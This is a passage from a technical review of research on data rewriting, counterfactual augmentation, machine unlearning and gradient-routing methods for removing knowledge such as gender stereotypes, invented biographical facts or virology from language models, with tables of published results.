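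On the larger corpus, rewriting helped little with gender and race, and the score for age got worse. A second benchmark also gave mixed results for age. The researchers suggest this is because people express age in many ways, from "I am a child" to "I was born 25 years ago".

Even with a perfect rewriter, someone has to decide which words belong to the variable. Qian and colleagues did not change "surgeon", because they wanted to break its association with men. Deciding is harder with topics, since a phrase such as "membrane fusion" could belong to either virology or cell biology. Qian and colleagues' rewriter turned Queen Victoria into a nonexistent King Victor. Lu and colleagues avoided such errors by not swapping words that refer to named people, but this left some of the correlation in place.

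Human editors can handle variables that no word list covers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. This left the genre of the film as it was, so "romantic" no longer predicted a good review or "horror" a bad one. They then compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their edited versions:

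| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM), originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Linear (SVM), with edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT, with edited versions | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Both classifiers became a little worse on ordinary film reviews and better on Amazon reviews of other products, where the old correlations are less useful.

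The whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, involved 713 workers and cost $10,778. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65, so editing a million reviews would take about 83,000 hours and cost $650,000, not including checking the results. Longer documents would take more time and be harder to edit. When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by 42% for the shortest reviews but only 16% for the longest, so a long text has no single obvious counterfactual.

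Language models have made this work much cheaper. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that machine-written counterfactuals gave better results than those of Kaushik and colleagues on most tests with reviews from other sources. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) use a word list to swap the gendered words in a sentence, use Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rewrite it with more context, and discard the 30% of results whose meaning is most uncertain to the smaller model they want to fine-tune. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which the smaller model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one.

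| | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.9 | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuned on swapped sentences | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuned on swapped sentences with added context | 78.7 | 75.3 |

Swapping alone did considerable damage, which the researchers attribute to swapped sentences differing from the pretraining text. Adding context repaired most of the damage. However, BERT still preferred the stereotyped completion 57.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% before fine-tuning and 50% for an unbiased model. The researchers fine-tuned only small models, the largest being Llama-3.2-1B, so they did not show that the method works in pretraining. The added context might also bring back some of the correlation, because the model that writes it learned from ordinary text.

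### Incomplete edits

Training on edited text does not always help. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding edited examples worked no better than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made the model less robust.

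*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains this with a linear classifier. Suppose two groups of features, r₁ and r₂, really indicate the label, while a third group, s, is only correlated with it. To flip the label, an ideal editor reverses r₁ and r₂ and leaves s alone. Then s occurs equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it. But if the editor reverses only r₁, r₂ also occurs equally often with both labels, so the classifier ignores r₂ as well.

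Whether this is worse than no augmentation depends on a, the share of the genuine signal that r₁ carries. The comparison here assumes that the genuine and spurious signals are equally strong and all variances are 1. When s no longer predicts the label, the classifier's squared distance from the ideal one is 1/6 without augmentation and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits. Incomplete edits therefore do harm if a is below 1/2. Joshi and He state a threshold of about 0.77, which does not follow from their stated assumptions, but the argument holds with either number.

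They found the same problem in real data. A model trained on edits that only inserted words was 79% accurate on other insertions but 55% accurate on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples was 69% accurate on those negation edits. Training on more kinds of edit, with the same number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset. The edits also strengthened an existing correlation between words such as "not" and contradictions, and accuracy on negated sentences that weren't contradictions fell from 63% to 56%.

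Language-model pretraining has no labels, so a cue that the editor misses stays correlated with its surroundings instead of becoming uninformative. The second problem does carry over. If a program always replaced virology with text about bacteria, it would create a new link between bacteria and every other subject in the edited documents.

### Removing gender from a trained model

In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) used swapped text to locate individual weights associated with gender stereotypes, whereas Webster and colleagues did not look for the units or directions that encode gender. They collected Wikipedia sentences that contained one gendered term and one stereotyped word, such as "childcare" or "programming". They then made two copies of this dataset, swapping terms wherever necessary so that every sentence fit the stereotype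 in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They fine-tuned a separate BERT model, with 110 million parameters, on each copy.

To compare the models, the researchers repeatedly trained each one, deleted the 10% of weights closest to zero and reset the rest to their initial values. They stopped when up to 40% of the weights were gone. The two models kept almost the same weights, with less than 0.5% surviving in one but not the other. Most of the differences were in the last few layers. The researchers also selected a second set of weights, those that survived in both models but differed most in value.

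Moving the selected weights towards the other model's values shifted the bias in the intended direction, while changing an equal number of random weights had little or no effect. Most edits raised perplexity only slightly, and accuracy on two language tasks fell by about 1% at most. But zeroing the weights that differed most between the two models, the edit closest to an ablation, raised perplexity by 9.5 points and did not change the bias as intended. Zeroing the weights that had survived pruning in only one model was much less harmful, perhaps because weights near the pruning threshold are already small.

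This experiment shows that a difference in the data can leave a small, editable trace in the weights. It does not test whether decorrelation helps, because gender and the stereotyped words are strongly correlated in both datasets, in opposite directions. The edits also change an association between gender and other concepts rather than deleting any of those concepts. Lutz and colleagues did not check whether the edited model retained the meaning of "aunt" or "programming", or try to restore the bias by retraining. Their method also needs a second model for comparison. When they edited a BERT model trained on unrelated text, the stereotyped model was a useful reference, but the model trained on the opposite correlation gave inconclusive results.

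Lu and colleagues had already applied the same removal to models trained with and without swapped text, a comparison this experiment lacks. The models resolved pronouns and learned their own word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. After training, the researchers removed the gender component from the embeddings of gender-neutral words such as "nurse". The table gives accuracy on ordinary text as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

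| Training text | Before removal | After removal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.10 | 66.04 | 3.06 |
| With swapped copies | 69.02 | 66.12 | 2.90 |

Swapping reduced the damage by only 0.16 points, and without error bars we can't tell whether that difference is real. In the model trained with swapped copies, removal also overshot, turning a bias close to zero into a clear preference for women. Removal changed only the embeddings, and the later layers had already adapted to them, so a method that removed gender throughout the network might benefit more from the swapped text.

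## Rewriting biographies so that single facts can be unlearned

Lu and colleagues compared training texts by removing gender, but only in word embeddings. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, made a similar comparison with whole language models. They taught models the same invented facts in differently written texts, then tried to make each model forget some of the facts and keep the rest. Of the experiments so far, this comes closest to testing the whole proposal, because it changes the text and then measures how much removal harms the remaining knowledge. It doesn't examine whether the text changed how the models represent the facts.

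### Four versions of the same facts

The facts come from two existing unlearning benchmarks. Eval-DU has 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, such as their parents, birthplaces and jobs. TOFU has twenty questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Because these people don't exist, the models can't have learned about them before fine-tuning. The researchers used ChatGPT-4o to write more versions of the texts, and named the extended datasets Eval-DU+ and TOFU+. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on both datasets, and Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B on Eval-DU+ only.

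The simplest version describes each fact once, as in "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." The second version has three paraphrases of each fact. The third has three paragraphs about each person that mix all the facts, so one sentence may give a person's birth year, home state and job. The fourth, which exists only for Eval-DU+, has a paragraph about each person with a separate sentence for each fact.

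The forget set for Eval-DU+ is 100 facts chosen at random, so most people have some facts to forget and some to keep. For TOFU+ it is all 40 facts about two of the authors.

### Gradient ascent, task vectors and Norm-AUC

Gradient ascent reverses normal training on the forget set, raising the error L so that the text becomes less and less probable:

θ_new = θ + η∇L(forget set)

Here θ stands for the parameters and η is the size of each step. The second method, task vectors, first trains a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy overfits it. It then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

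θ_new = θ − α(θ_overfit − θ)

As the researchers used them, neither method does anything to protect the retain set, so both also destroy facts that the model should keep.

The forget text can be the exact text the model learned the fact from, one new description of the fact, or three new descriptions. To test whether a model still retains the fact, the researchers use another new wording and record the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If they reused the wording of the forget text, a model could pass the test by losing one sentence while retaining the fact.

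They repeat this at increasing strengths of unlearning, divide the average scores on the forget and retain sets by their starting values, and plot the retain score against the forget score. Norm-AUC is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the model forgets all the targeted facts before it loses any others, and 0.5 if both kinds disappear at the same rate. A value below 0.5 means the facts to keep disappear faster.

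If the retain score were a fixed power of the forget score, a model with a Norm-AUC of 0.50 would lose half of its retain score by the time it had lost half of its forget score. The loss in retain score would be 37% with a Norm-AUC of 0.60 and 33% with 0.63.

### A small gain from paraphrases

Wu and colleagues report that paraphrases matched or beat single descriptions in 44 of 48 comparisons, although their printed scores give 43. Paraphrases won or tied in 19 of the 24 comparisons that use Norm-AUC and won all 24 that use AUC.

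AUC doesn't divide by the starting values. It adds a straight line from the start of each curve to the point where both scores are 1. If both scores start at p, this gives

AUC = 0.5 + p²(Norm-AUC − 0.5)

A model that knew the facts better at the start therefore gets a higher AUC, as long as its Norm-AUC is above 0.5. Paraphrases raised Llama2-7B's starting score on Eval-DU+ from 0.47 to 0.68, so if its Norm-AUC stayed at 0.60, its AUC would still rise from 0.52 to 0.55. On TOFU+, the starting scores were only 0.12 and 0.16, and AUC was 0.51 with paraphrases and 0.50 without them in all six comparisons. Paraphrases thus gave a higher AUC in every comparison partly because the models had learned the facts better.

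The average gain on Norm-AUC was 0.03. It was 0.06 for Gemma2-2B but only 0.01 for Llama3-8B, and the researchers give no error bars. Paraphrases also scored at least as well in 39 of 48 comparisons when the test used the original training texts. But the best score in that test, 0.90, came from a model trained on single descriptions and then unlearned with exactly the same text.

The amount of training on each fact differed too. Llama2-7B was trained for five passes on either version of the data, and each fact appeared three times as often in the paraphrased version. A fairer comparison would repeat the single description three times.

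A developer might get the same benefit without changing the training data. The next table shows Norm-AUC averaged over both unlearning methods and all four combinations of model and dataset, with only new descriptions as forget text.

| | One description in the forget text | Three descriptions in the forget text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one description | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Trained on three paraphrases | 0.63 | 0.65 |

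Varying the forget text helped about as much as varying the training text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also recommends varying the forget text, but for a different reason. It finds that unlearning mainly suppresses sentence patterns rather than the key words in them, so later training on similar sentences can undo the unlearning.

### Facts that share a paragraph

Text layout made a larger difference than paraphrasing. The table shows average Norm-AUC on Eval-DU+, again with only new descriptions as forget text.

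| Training text | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description per fact | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three paraphrases per fact | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mixed paragraphs | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Mixed paragraphs, forgetting whole people | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Paragraphs of separate sentences | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

After training on mixed paragraphs, most unlearning scores were close to 0.5, meaning that unlearning erased the facts it should have kept about as fast as the targeted ones. These models started with almost the same knowledge scores as those trained on single descriptions, so weaker learning doesn't explain the result. Giving each fact its own sentence raised the unlearning scores by 0.09 to 0.14, nearly back to the level of single descriptions.

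In another test, the researchers kept the mixed paragraphs but changed the forget set to all 102 facts about twelve people. No paragraph then contained both facts to forget and facts to keep about its main subject. This raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. On TOFU+, where the forget set already included every fact about each chosen author, models trained on mixed paragraphs scored 0.58 to 0.60.

Wu and colleagues attribute both improvements to less entanglement between the facts. But forgetting everything about twelve people may be easier than forgetting scattered facts, regardless of how the text is laid out, because the model doesn't have to distinguish between facts about the same person. To isolate the effect of the paragraphs, they would also have to test the new forget set on the models trained on single descriptions.

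The gain from separate sentences may also come from their similarity to the forget text. The new descriptions in that text are single sentences, so they look more like the separate sentences than like the mixed paragraphs. A similar match seems to matter in the mixed-paragraph models. With gradient ascent, these models scored 0.53 to 0.54 when the forget text was the original paragraphs, and 0.45 to 0.50 when it was new sentences about the targeted facts alone. The original paragraphs scored higher even though, if the targets are spread evenly, they also contain more than half of the facts to keep. Matching the training text apparently helped more than leaving out the other facts.

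Neither kind of rewriting makes the facts statistically independent. Richard Perry has the same job and children in every version, and all his facts still appear together in the paragraphs of separate sentences. Breaking the link between his name and his job would require texts in which he has other jobs, and the model would then not learn his job at all. The rewriting changes which facts share a sentence, a much weaker intervention than filling in the missing combinations of two subjects.

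Putting facts in separate sentences may still be useful because developers can do it without guessing which facts will need removing. They would have to guess to keep whole paragraphs free of targeted facts, and a developer who knew the targets could consider deleting them outright.

Fine-tuning on TOFU+ also seems to have weakened Llama2-7B's general abilities, most of all with mixed paragraphs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, the model scored 40.0% before fine-tuning. Afterward it scored 33.5% with single descriptions, 33.2% with paraphrases and 28.4% with mixed paragraphs. The researchers describe the models' general abilities as largely intact, which fits the Eval-DU+ models better than the TOFU+ models.

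### Why wording might matter

An earlier experiment on how models store facts suggests a mechanism. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. These are the results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters:

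| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, same wording, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained linear classifiers to predict each fact from the model's last layer at different points in a biography. With one biography in a fixed order, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. The model had memorised the text, but it relied on the preceding words to produce the fact. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared, because the model had linked each fact directly to the person's name.

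Rewording and shuffling the biographies is a kind of decorrelation, since it weakens the link between a fact and the text around it. When the researchers shuffled the biographies but always put the university before the major, the model relied on the university to predict the major. Rewriting can't fix every such case. For example, the employer determines the city where a person works, and the model tended to link the city to the employer instead of the person.

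Paraphrased training text helped unlearning in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The reason may be that every wording leads to a fact through the same name, so unlearning the fact in one wording also removes it in others. Their results don't support this explanation very well. If it were right, paraphrases should help most when the forget text uses a new wording, but the average gain was 0.022 with new wordings and 0.045 with the exact training texts. When the exact training texts were used, the models trained on paraphrases also had three forget texts per fact instead of one.

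Allen-Zhu and Li also studied where in a sentence a fact becomes readable, but that doesn't show which neurons or weights encode it. Making all six facts readable at the name could even make it harder to remove just one, if the directions that represent them overlap. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't measure this overlap or delete any facts. Wybitul and colleagues controlled the separation directly by masking gradients.

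Rewriting part of a dataset can affect how a model stores facts from the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 other people to the training data, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though their biographies had not changed. A developer might therefore need to rewrite only part of a corpus to change how a model stores facts throughout it, but couldn't assume that the effects would be limited to that part.

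A model may not store a fact in a single place, even if it can state the fact in many wordings. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and found small sets of neurons and attention heads (parts that carry information between words) that a model needs for one fact in one question format. Deleting one set could, for example, impair the model's answer to an open question but have little effect on its answer to a multiple-choice question about the same fact, although some formats overlapped more than others. Wu and colleagues tested in the same format they trained on, whether sentences or questions, so they could have missed facts that survived in another format.

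Small changes in wording can matter too. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared ways of rephrasing a question to an unlearned model. The correct answer was more accessible when the rephrased question had a modal verb, such as "could" or "might", than when it had a different word order.

### Facts from pretraining

Wu and colleagues removed only facts learned in fine-tuning, after pretraining had given each model most of its knowledge. Such facts may be unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in two models that process images and text, fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass of unlearning, while pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly.

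How often a model has seen a fact also affects how well the fact can be unlearned. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as another, in varied wordings. They then used gradient ascent on questions about people's employers, this time with a term that protected the retain set. In a model with 20 million parameters, the answer score on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete the employer's name in a biography, it still scored about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group. Larger models kept even more of the biographies while failing the questions.

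Paraphrasing only the facts that might need removing could therefore make them harder to remove. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by paraphrasing every fact equally, and their score measures how fast the target facts disappear relative to everything else. The two results are compatible, but a developer who reworded only the virology in a corpus would be closer to what Krishnan and colleagues tested.

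Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data are public. They used real facts, such as the capitals of countries, and counted how often the two names in each fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other. Facts with high counts were harder to unlearn.

### Co-occurrence and leakage after unlearning

Shah, Hu and Le (2025) report in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* that frequent co-occurrence doesn't protect a fact from every unlearning method. They tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books and of United States senators from 2000 to 2010 from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each subject, they built a graph linking the people, places and other things that occur together in the books or in Wikipedia articles.

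They call a prompt more entangled if it names more things close to the centre of this graph. Their main measure adds up, over everything the prompt names,

(number of mentions) × 0.85^(number of links to the nearest central name)

A prompt scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 if it mentions Harry Potter once and a character two links from the nearest central name once. The score is based on the prompt and the source text, so it isn't direct evidence that the model shares neurons between the facts.

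The researchers compared two unlearning methods. The first, WHP (named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*), trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. The second, GA+KL, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's score and how much of the model's response was factual.

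| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

After WHP, the model still recalled more when a prompt named well-connected people, but after GA+KL it recalled less, for both subjects and in all four models. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. If so, sharing parameters makes facts easier to forget when all of them are targets, but it would still be a problem when some have to stay, as in the mixed paragraphs.

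Their evidence that entanglement causes the difference is weaker. They rewrote prompts to name more or fewer people and found that recall changed as the correlations predicted. But they didn't change the training data, and rewriting a prompt also changes how many hints it contains, as when they replaced four senators' names with "several senators". Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average score, so recall after GA+KL should have been lower for them than for plain questions. Instead, it was 5 to 17 percentage points higher for both subjects in all four models.

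The change of sign still matters when comparing two versions of a corpus. Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent and task vectors, and the layout that worked best with those methods may not be the best for a method like WHP.

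## Assigning knowledge to parameters by masking gradients

Wu and colleagues changed the text, then had to find out how easily the facts could be separated. With gradient routing, developers leave the text and its correlations unchanged and choose in advance which parameters will learn from which documents. After training, they delete the parameters assigned to the subject they want to remove. They still have to label the documents on that subject, but they don't need to fill in missing combinations with edited or synthetic text.

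### Blocking the learning signal

Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction. The backward pass then works out the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the error. It starts at the error and works back through the network, one operation at a time. Cloud and colleagues multiply each of these steps by a weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

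g(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here v is a value in the network, g(v) is its gradient, and the sum covers every value u that the network computes directly from v. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting α to 0 for a connection stops any gradient from passing back through it. The α values for an example make up its mask.

Masks don't change the forward pass, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction. The researchers replace a layer's activity a with m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a), where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. This sum equals a for any mask.

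They first tried this on an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the gradients from images of 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and those from images of 5 to 9 to the bottom 16, and added a penalty on total activity. Then they trained a separate decoder on the bottom half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. An autoencoder trained on only one group of digits produces codes from which a decoder can reconstruct the other group quite well, so the masks separated groups that would normally share features. Presumably they did this by making each half learn the common strokes separately.

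### Expand, route, ablate

To remove knowledge from language models, Cloud and colleagues used a three-step procedure:

1. **Expand:** add new neurons, with random weights, to some of the layers.
2. **Route:** train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, which makes them worse at predicting those words.
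3. **Ablate:** delete the added neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

The researchers tested expand-route-ablate on a model with 28 million parameters, using the children's stories about forests and trees from the first section. When all the forget stories were labelled, training a new model without them made the removal hardest to undo. When some labels were missing, expand-route-ablate removed more than this filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forget stories. However, performance on the retain set got worse as the researchers routed more data.

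They also tested Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a standard method for models that have already been trained. As Wybitul and colleagues describe it, RMU fine-tunes the model so that forget text pushes one layer's activity in random directions, while retain text produces the same activity as before. RMU gave the highest error on the forget stories at first, but retraining undid most of the increase. Expand-route-ablate had a higher error after retraining, but only because it had damaged the model in general. After correcting for that damage, the researchers found the two methods about equally robust. Combining them worked better than either alone.

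In a larger test, they tried to remove virology knowledge from a 700-million-parameter model. They routed only 20 words and word pieces to 80 hidden neurons in each of the first eight layers. After ablating those neurons, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text for 32 steps, then retrained it on two passages from WMDP-bio, a text collection for testing the removal of hazardous biology knowledge. The table shows how much the loss rose above its original value.

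| | WMDP-bio text | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| After ablation | +1.69 | +1.94 |
| After repair and retraining | +0.18 | +0.03 |

Ablation alone harmed ordinary text more than virology. The selective effect on virology appeared only after the repair. It extended beyond the routed words, since the loss on the rest of the WMDP-bio text still rose by 0.17. But the routed words included "DNA", "cell" and "tumor" as well as "virus" and "influenza", and the researchers didn't test cell biology separately. Considerable damage to it could go unnoticed in the average over web text.

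### Absorption

Routing a few words also affected related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and, wherever the next word was "California", let the model learn only through one dimension of the activity that passes between its middle layers. The words whose output weights aligned most closely with that dimension were several forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

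They call this effect absorption. Training on labelled text builds useful features in the assigned region. Because the region is also active on unlabelled text, those features help predict related passages in that text. This lowers the error on those passages, so training does little to build the same features elsewhere. In the small ReLU networks of Jarvis and colleagues, shared pathways similarly reduced the error early and left less for specialised pathways to learn.

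A comparison with DEMix, an older method, supports this explanation. DEMix gives each kind of data its own block of neurons and switches off the other blocks. Unlabelled forget stories therefore went through the retain block, which learned from them. Deleting the forget block increased the error on forget stories only when every forget story was labelled.

Absorption makes gradient routing less dependent on complete labels, but it may also draw in knowledge that the developer wants to keep. The list above gives reason to worry that removing knowledge of California would also remove knowledge of Oregon. Cloud and colleagues did not ablate that dimension, so we don't know how much knowledge of Oregon would have been lost.

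### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In every layer, they assign one of the 32 attention heads and 64 hidden neurons to the forget set. All other parameters are retain parameters. Each training text then follows one of three rules:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
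|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "forget" | Whole network | Gradients of retain parameters set to zero | Forget parameters |
| Labelled "retain" | Forget parameters set to zero | Normal | Retain parameters |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | All |

The rule for retain text trains the rest of the network to work without the forget parameters, so deleting them later does less harm. Only a small random sample needs the retain label. In the Wikipedia experiment below, it was 10% of the non-biology text.

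Masking the gradients of parameters instead of activities prevents forget text from changing weights that the developer means to keep. If a mask blocks the learning signal at a hidden neuron, the weights leading into the neuron stop changing, but those leading out of it can still change, because their gradient depends on the neuron's activity and the error at the layer's output. Blocking the signal also distorts the gradients of earlier layers. SGTM avoids both problems by calculating every gradient on forget text normally and only then discarding those of the retain parameters. On Wikipedia, the older method, which masks the gradients of activities, was so inefficient that its final model had roughly the same losses as a model trained without biology articles had after only 20% of its training.

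### A bilingual corpus with independent variables

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM by trying to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish, using a corpus that already meets the strictest version of the data proposal. They had a language model translate a set of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions. Because each story appears once in each language, language and content are independent, except that the length limit cuts off the endings of long stories more often in Spanish.

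This would have been a good opportunity to test whether independence alone localises knowledge. A researcher could train a model on the corpus in the ordinary way, look for units that respond only to Spanish, ablate them, and measure how well the model still predicts English. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on this corpus as baselines, but they don't report ablating any part of one. Their results therefore show what masks can do when the variables are independent, but not whether the masks were necessary.

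The masks worked well. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the ablated model was nearly as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. Its English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data, 80% of the way through its training.

To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the retain parameters, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

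These figures may be too low. Ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which inflates the loss even if the underlying knowledge remains. The researchers corrected for this elsewhere by retraining an adjustment for each output word, but they didn't do so when measuring leakage.

The researchers also looked for absorption directly by measuring the gradients from each kind of text without masking. As expected, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than English text did. But in the retain parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked. They suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters.

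### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The Wikipedia experiment used correlated data, which makes it a better test of the alternative to decorrelation. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens. Their forget set was the 3.7% of the text that Wikipedia's own topic classifier put under biology. They compared SGTM with "weak filtering", which leaves out the biology articles, and "strict filtering", which also leaves out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

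They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. A 99% penalty on biology means that an ordinary model would reach the same performance with 1% of its training.

| Test articles | SGTM, after ablation | Weak filtering | Strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
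| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. The paper gives SGTM's general penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

The middle row matters most for entanglement. SGTM removed more biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the related subjects than strict filtering did, but it lost far more of that knowledge than weak filtering did. Some of the loss is probably unavoidable, since medicine depends on biology. Some may also come from absorption, if the biology parameters learned things needed only for medical articles, but the experiment can't separate these two causes.

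Labelling whole documents can also make the masks reproduce a correlation in the data. In the earlier table of 100 documents, with cells of 45, 5, 5 and 45, a developer who labels every virology document "forget" also labels 45 of the 50 documents on cell biology. Under SGTM's rules, those 45 change only the virology parameters, so the rest of the network has only five documents from which to learn cell biology. Ablation could then remove most of what the model knows about cell biology. In the table with no documents on cell biology alone, the rest of the network would have no documents from which to learn it.

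More documents that cover only cell biology would therefore help a developer who uses masks, so decorrelation may be useful alongside gradient routing as well as in place of it. Routing individual words, as Cloud and colleagues did, could also make the labels more precise, but a word such as "cell" belongs to both subjects.

### Recovering the biology

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the biology knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology articles as well as the ordinary model did.

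| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filtering | 85 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filtering | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Undoing SGTM took about two-thirds that much biology text, while undoing RMU took less than a tenth as much.

SGTM's lead over weak filtering is partly due to its slightly worse general performance. When the researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early, at the same general loss as SGTM, the two models took about equally long to recover. SGTM's biology loss even fell faster at the start, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

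Much of the biology was missing from the SGTM model even before ablation. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85%, presumably because so few parameters could learn from the biology articles. A developer who wants to offer the knowledge to some users and withhold it from others needs a model that knows more biology before ablation. Shilov and colleagues trained one by assigning 256 neurons per layer to biology and letting biology text also update the word embeddings and some of the shared weights. Its penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% after. This model knew more biology than the first one before ablation, but it also retained more afterward.

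### A module for each subject

Anthropic points out that filtering produces a single model with fixed capabilities, so a developer who wants a version with virology and another without it has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get all the versions from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small block of neurons to every layer for each subject that a developer may want to remove:

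h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the layer's large core block, which is always on. The other blocks are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiments. On general text, the core always learns, and with a probability of 0.2 a randomly chosen module is on and learns too. This trains the core to work with or without a module.

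GRAM therefore lets some virology into the core on purpose. To measure the effect, Roland and colleagues varied the probability in a small model trained on children's stories, treating four story topics as the subjects to remove. They report results as compute ratios, where 1 means as good as an ordinary model at the end of training, and 0.7 means as good as that model after 70% of its training.

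| Chance that a topic's text updates the core | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off | Module off, after fine-tuning on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Strict separation gave the cleanest removal but made the model worse at everything, including the topics it was meant to keep. The text was the same in both rows, so the separation itself caused the decline. A developer who separated subjects by changing the data might see a similar decline if the subjects benefit from shared features.

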